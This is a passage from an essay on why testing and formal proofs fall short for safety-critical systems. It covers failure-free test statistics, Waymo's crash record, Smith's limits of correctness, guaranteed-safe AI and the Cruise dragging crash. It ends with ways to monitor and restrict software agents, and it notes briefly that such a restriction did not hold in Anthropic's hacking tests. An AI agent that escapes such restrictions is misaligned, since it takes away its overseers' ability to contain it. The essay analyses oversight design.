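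They concluded that engineers must either accept less demanding requirements or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment, and wrote that "neither option is very appealing".

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a paper of the same year. One way to see the difficulty is to ask what a person with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run for t₀ hours without failing. On a standard way of representing such ignorance, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

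t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is one in two, and the chance that it will run another million is about one in 1,000. Anyone who is confident that it will run for the million hours must have had other reasons to be confident before the test.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and found its basic message still valid, but they rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to all systems. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. A nuclear protection system may need only a few lines of code, whereas air traffic control involves many interacting systems. Faster computers also allow much longer simulated tests, though engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each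 result is correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a British nuclear plant proposed at the time was supposed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for a plant designed 20 years earlier.

Like the Good–Turing estimate, these calculations assume conditions stay the same. Butler and Finelli treat the probability of failure per input as constant, and note that the problem is even harder if it changes. The test must also count the right failures. If a hospital had scored MYCIN only on whether its drugs would kill the bacteria, the cholera patient's death would have counted as a success. Failure-free testing therefore covers hazards nobody has listed if they arise during the test about as often as they will later and somebody recognizes the harm.

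### 271 million miles

Driverless taxis now supply this kind of evidence on a large scale. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024, counting crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports the results, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans.

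| Type of crash | Miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 271.3 | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 271.3 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian (Waymo) | 271.3 | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Reportable to police (IIHS) | 50 | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–76% |

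The counts are approximate because some are calculated from rounded percentages and rates. The intervals come from the standard formula for rare, independent events and treat the human rates as exact. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, reported its own intervals. For example, it found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

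This is strong evidence that the cars injure people less often than average human drivers do on the streets where they operate. The insurers' researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, though they used different criteria for which crashes to count. They found that the rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and only 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. They could not assess other companies' fleets, because those companies do not publish how far their cars drive without a human.

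The intervals omit some sources of error. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, and Waymo adjusts the human figure for injury crashes using a national estimate that may not fit each city. Waymo also doesn't count a crash as serious until it has the police report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%.

The record supports much weaker claims about deaths. About 100 people die on US roads each day, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, or roughly one death per 88 million miles. A fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 263 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below this average, and any death would raise the requirement. It would need at least 2.6 billion miles to show that its rate is below a tenth of the average. Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistical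 comparison of fatal crashes.

Rates like those demanded of aircraft would take far more driving to demonstrate. If Waymo's cars have averaged 20 miles per hour, they have driven for about 13.6 million hours. Supporting a claim of one in a billion per hour would take 3 billion hours, more than 200 times as long.

The same arithmetic limits what the record can show about a hazard that has never appeared in it. If a type of accident has not happened in 271 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in 90 million miles. The fleet had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March (Quartz, 2026), so it was adding about 50 million every three months. At that pace, such an accident could happen every five or six months without contradicting the record.

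The miles are also less varied than one might expect from their number. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. It also combines many software releases, so it measures their average record rather than the safety of the latest one. Failures are not always independent, because cars with the same software can all meet the same problem at once, as they did during the San Francisco power cut. A taxi that blocks a street without hitting anything does not appear in the table.

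Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough. Engineers break down the possible hazards, set acceptance criteria and assess the evidence. Waymo makes this decision before the release has driven any public miles without a human behind the wheel, so engineers use the crash record later, to check whether the process has been working.

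## Can a proof of safety hold when its model of the world is incomplete?

A crash record comes too late to inform the decision to release new software. A mathematical proof could inform it, because a proof can cover every case its terms describe, including cases no test car has met. The field of *formal verification* produces such proofs. An engineer writes a *specification*, a formal statement of what a program should do, and proves that the program satisfies it.

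Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), a computer scientist at Xerox, argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that these proofs leave out the most important relationship, the one between the model and the world. Smith wrote the paper for a meeting of physicians on accidental nuclear war and began with a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. The people assessing the threat disbelieved the report, partly because the station was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

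### What a proof of correctness proves

Smith's argument has four premises:

1. Programmers write both the program and its specification in terms of some model of the world.
2. A proof of correctness shows that anything that follows the program satisfies the specification.
3. Every model leaves things out, and has to, because nobody can reason about everything at once.
4. A running program acts on the world, not on the model.

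A system can therefore satisfy its specification and still do something terrible. A proof about the Thule software would have covered only the objects in its model, and the moon was not one of them. Simulations have the same gap, because programmers build them from models too. Smith observed that logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but "no theory" of how models relate to the world.

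Specifications can also fail to match what people want. Smith's example is a program that splits a number C into two factors, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, the program may answer 1 and 14, and the proof still holds. Forbidding the answer 1 still allows −1 and −14. Such proofs show only that two formal descriptions agree, so Smith wanted to call this property "relative consistency".

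A proof therefore shows only that the system will satisfy its specification in the world if the model is accurate in every respect that bears on the specification. A given model may still be accurate, and there may be good evidence that it is. Smith accepted that people reasonably trust programs that have worked for a long time in their real setting.

Ladkin replied in *Limiting Program Verification* that the lack of a theory in 1985 did not show that no theory was possible. A description can also be true despite leaving something out, as "My jacket is red" is true without mentioning the jacket's size. Some programs, such as one that finds the greatest common divisor of two small numbers, have a purely mathematical subject, so their specifications can be exactly right. Engineers can also write some of their doubts into the specification, for example by proving "P, or the hardware has failed"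 instead of P.

The jacket example works because the sentence describes something that is there. A safety claim is usually that something will not happen, and it can be false because the model leaves something out. "Only missiles produce echoes like these" is false because the moon produces them too. Ladkin conceded that it may be impossible to establish that the specification of a missile-warning system or a drug-dispensing machine matches what its users want. The practical question is whether engineers can make the model's claims weak enough to be true and still prove something useful.

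### A model that allows for its own errors

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious research agenda for doing this. It has three parts. A *world model* describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The AI system can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can check it or its outputs.

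Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to *over-approximate* them, which means allowing more possibilities than can occur. If probabilities are available, the model can use a distribution over several theories. If not, it can use a set of possible behaviors, and the verifier has to check every one. The second method suits modeling people, whose behavior is hard to predict.

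Suppose a taxi travels at 10 meters per second and takes two seconds to stop. The model assumes only that a pedestrian moves at up to 2 meters per second in any direction, so she could be anywhere within 4 meters of her present position by the time the taxi stops. If the taxi can avoid that whole circle, it is safe wherever she goes. But some people run faster than that. Raising the limit to 8 meters per second widens the circle to 16 meters, and a taxi that has to avoid every such circle can hardly use a street with sidewalks.

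Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) had warned of this cost in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. In heavy traffic, they wrote, over-approximation would probably produce so many false reports of danger that verification became useless. They also thought it might be impossible even to define all the variables that matter. (Sanjit Seshia later became one of the core contributors to the Guaranteed Safe AI paper.)

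Wider ranges do not account for a missing variable. In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. However large that set is, every possible next state belongs to the fixed set of states, S. For example, a version of MYCIN could have allowed for every possible mixture of bacteria without including a state in which the patient was dead.

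A model can, however, cover causes it does not list if it limits their effects. Suppose a model of a heated house contains only the temperature and the claim that it never falls by more than 2 degrees Celsius a minute. An alarm that sounds at 10 degrees then gives at least five minutes' warning before the house reaches freezing, whether the cause is a broken window, a cold snap or something nobody has thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues include a general version of this idea, in which a simplified model is a "sound abstraction" if it allows for everything the detailed system can do. I think this is the best answer to Smith's third premise, since such a model is incomplete without being wrong. But the limit of 2 degrees is a claim about the world, and the evidence for it has to come from outside the proof.

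How likely the model is to be wrong also matters. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A proof that covers n steps then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps a second, this lower bound is about 96% for an hour but only 42% for a day. The value of ε has to be estimated from experience, which assumes that conditions stay the same.

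### Is the world too complicated?

Some proposed applications need models that nobody knows how to build. One is a machine that would make DNA only after a proof that the risk of harm was below a set limit. Such a proof requires a model of how molecules cause disease. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, compares such demands on biology to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

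Proponents of safety proofs have three replies to the general objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens as the model gets less reliable. Second, if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

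The reply about dangerous plans is the weakest. An attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every action the system might take. A system can also do great harm by accident. The point about assumptions is right, and explicit assumptions are easier for outsiders to challenge, but approaches differ in which assumptions they need. Unlike a proof, a test on real roads can reveal a hazard that nobody has put in a model.

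Narrower guarantees look much more achievable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a program based on the wider agenda. Nora Ammann, who directs the program, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Ammann has since revised that plan. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes one project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Smith named warehouse inventories and bacterial infections of the blood, MYCIN's specialty, as fields whose objects and relations are fairly clear in advance, and so would have considered supply chains a promising choice.

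Proofs are becoming easier to produce. In 1985, according to Smith, the state of the art was verifying programs of a few hundred lines. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examines whether language models can fix problems in real software and supply machine-checked proofs of the fixes. The guarantee still depends on whether the axioms are sound and whether the verified program matches the one that actually runs. The researchers check both by testing and audit. In a few cases, the proof language could not express the relevant behavior, such as a side effect that depends on when a program loads a module. Better provers do not solve these problems, so more of the remaining difficulty lies in the model and the specification.

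### Proving less and monitoring the rest

Engineers can also prove that a system is safe under stated assumptions and have a monitor check those assumptions as the system runs. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that this check is needed because nobody can confirm assumptions about an environment before knowing what it will be. The monitor also needs a proof that its alarms correspond to real violations, because the software that delivers its inputs may change their format.

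*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) proposes that an engineer start with the system and work out what the world must be like for the system to be safe. The usual order is to describe the world first and then prove the system safe in it. The worked example is a driverless car traveling at 20 meters per second past a line of slow cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. A laser sensor measures the positions and speeds of the slow cars, which are labeled A to E from nearest to farthest.

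1. The true goal is never to hit any object. The car cannot check this, because nobody has a complete list of objects.
2. The engineer substitutes a goal the car can check, which is not to hit any *detected* object in the next two seconds. This is legitimate only if it implies the true goal for those two seconds. Here it does, because the example assumes a perfect sensor that covers the whole scene.
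3. The engineer works out what could defeat the car's strategy of driving straight and braking if something enters its path. Lanes are 3 meters wide and cars 2 meters, so there is 1 meter between two cars in the middle of their lanes. Car B would have to drift sideways at 0.5 meters per second to cross that gap in two seconds. Car A is closer, and Seshia sets its limit at 1 meter per second. The others are beyond the braking distance of 40 meters.
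4. The assumption is therefore that A drifts at less than 1 meter per second and B at less than 0.5. The car checks this every few milliseconds and switches to a more cautious mode if it fails.

In general, the engineer looks for an assumption Ψ that guarantees the goal Φ in every environment consistent with the sensor model:

Ψ → Φ

Ψ should be as weak as possible, so that the car does not give up unnecessarily. It must also be quick to check and must fail well before Φ does. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies a similar method to systems that contain a neural network. The network is too complex to verify, so the method computes the conditions the network's outputs must meet for the rest of the system to be safe, then monitors whether they meet them.

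The gain is considerable because the car does not need to represent why B is drifting. A sleeping driver and a burst tire would both show up as sideways speed. But oil on the road would lengthen the braking distance without changing the speed of A or B, and no monitor checks for it. The two seconds also need checking, because that is how long the car takes to cover 40 meters at full speed. Braking evenly to a stop over that distance takes four seconds, which gives B twice as long to drift into its path.

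### Notice trouble and stop

Monitoring suggests a more general answer to unmodeled situations, which is that a system need not understand what has gone wrong if it can notice trouble and fall back on a simple, safe action. This argument needs three conditions:

- The trouble has to change something the system measures and checks.
- The system has to detect it early enough to act.
- Some available action has to be safe in the situation the system is actually in.

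Checking a stated assumption is easier than detecting novelty in general, which no method can do in every possible world. But no monitor checks an assumption that nobody stated. The fallback also relies on its own model, though usually a smaller one. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose that a driverless car have a backup system with fewer safety requirements and weaker assumptions about the road. They note that simply switching off the main controller of a moving car would not be safe.

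At Thule, people were the fallback, and they had time to think. Smith suggested negotiating treaties to slow weapons systems down, which would help with the second condition. Fallbacks can also fail for unrelated reasons. Smith reports that when staff first recognized the moon problem, an attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

### Twenty feet in San Francisco

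On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, carried out a fallback maneuver that badly worsened a crash. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from reports that Cruise had commissioned. A woman was crossing against the signal when a human driver in the next lane hit her and knocked her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked too late for an object it could not reliably identify, hit her at 18.6 mph, and ran over her with its front wheel.

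| Seconds after the taxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop with the woman underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects a slipping wheel and begins a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops after dragging her about 20 feet |

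Pulling over was meant to bring the taxi to a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely. This is often sensible after a side impact, but the taxi had already stopped, and staying still was far safer for the woman than moving.

One of the taxi's side cameras had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The first condition therefore requires both a sensor that detects the problem and software that uses the signal in its decision. The taxi was stationary and could have waited, so timing was not the main obstacle to avoiding the dragging. The third condition failed because moving was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software did not establish this first.

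A check on the wheels ended the dragging. Her body resisted the taxi's motion, which made a wheel spin, and the software responded to the spin without representing its cause. Without that check, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. This is good evidence that monitoring effects can help in a situation nobody modeled, but also that it can detect the problem too late to prevent harm.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision and not move until it has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. That would probably have prevented the dragging. But Cruise had faced strong criticism for taxis that stopped and blocked traffic, and a later power cut in San Francisco left many cars waiting for help at once. Waiting is a better default after a car hits someone, but it is not safe everywhere. For example, a car that has been hit on a railway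 crossing should move if it can.

### A thermostat, a car and a software agent

A thermostat nearly meets all three conditions for the hazard it was built to control. It measures temperature directly, a house heats and cools slowly, and switching off the boiler is usually safe, though not for long in a hard frost. A separate cut-off can guard against a faulty sensor. But a boiler can fill a house with carbon monoxide while the temperature stays normal, and the thermostat will not react. A carbon monoxide alarm can detect the gas, but people must know the gas is a hazard before they can decide to install one.

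A driverless car meets the conditions much of the time. Many kinds of trouble show up as an object in its path or an unexpected movement, and at low speed the car can often stop in time. Cases are difficult when the danger develops within a second or when the right action depends on a fact the software does not have, such as whether someone is under the car.

For a general software agent, all three conditions depend heavily on where it works. A monitor can log every command, but a command that is harmless on a test machine may do damage on a company's live system, and the log may not show which system it ran on. The harm can also be done as soon as the agent sends a message or publishes a file, so a check has to come before the action. Stopping is usually safe if the agent is editing a private copy of the code, but less safe if it has just taken a hospital's appointment system offline for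 an update.

Engineers can make the conditions easier to meet by restricting what the agent can affect. They can have it work on a copy, keep backups it cannot delete, and require a person's approval before changes go live. Like the limit on how fast a house can cool, these measures cover causes nobody has listed, but only if the restriction holds, and it did not hold in Anthropic's hacking tests.
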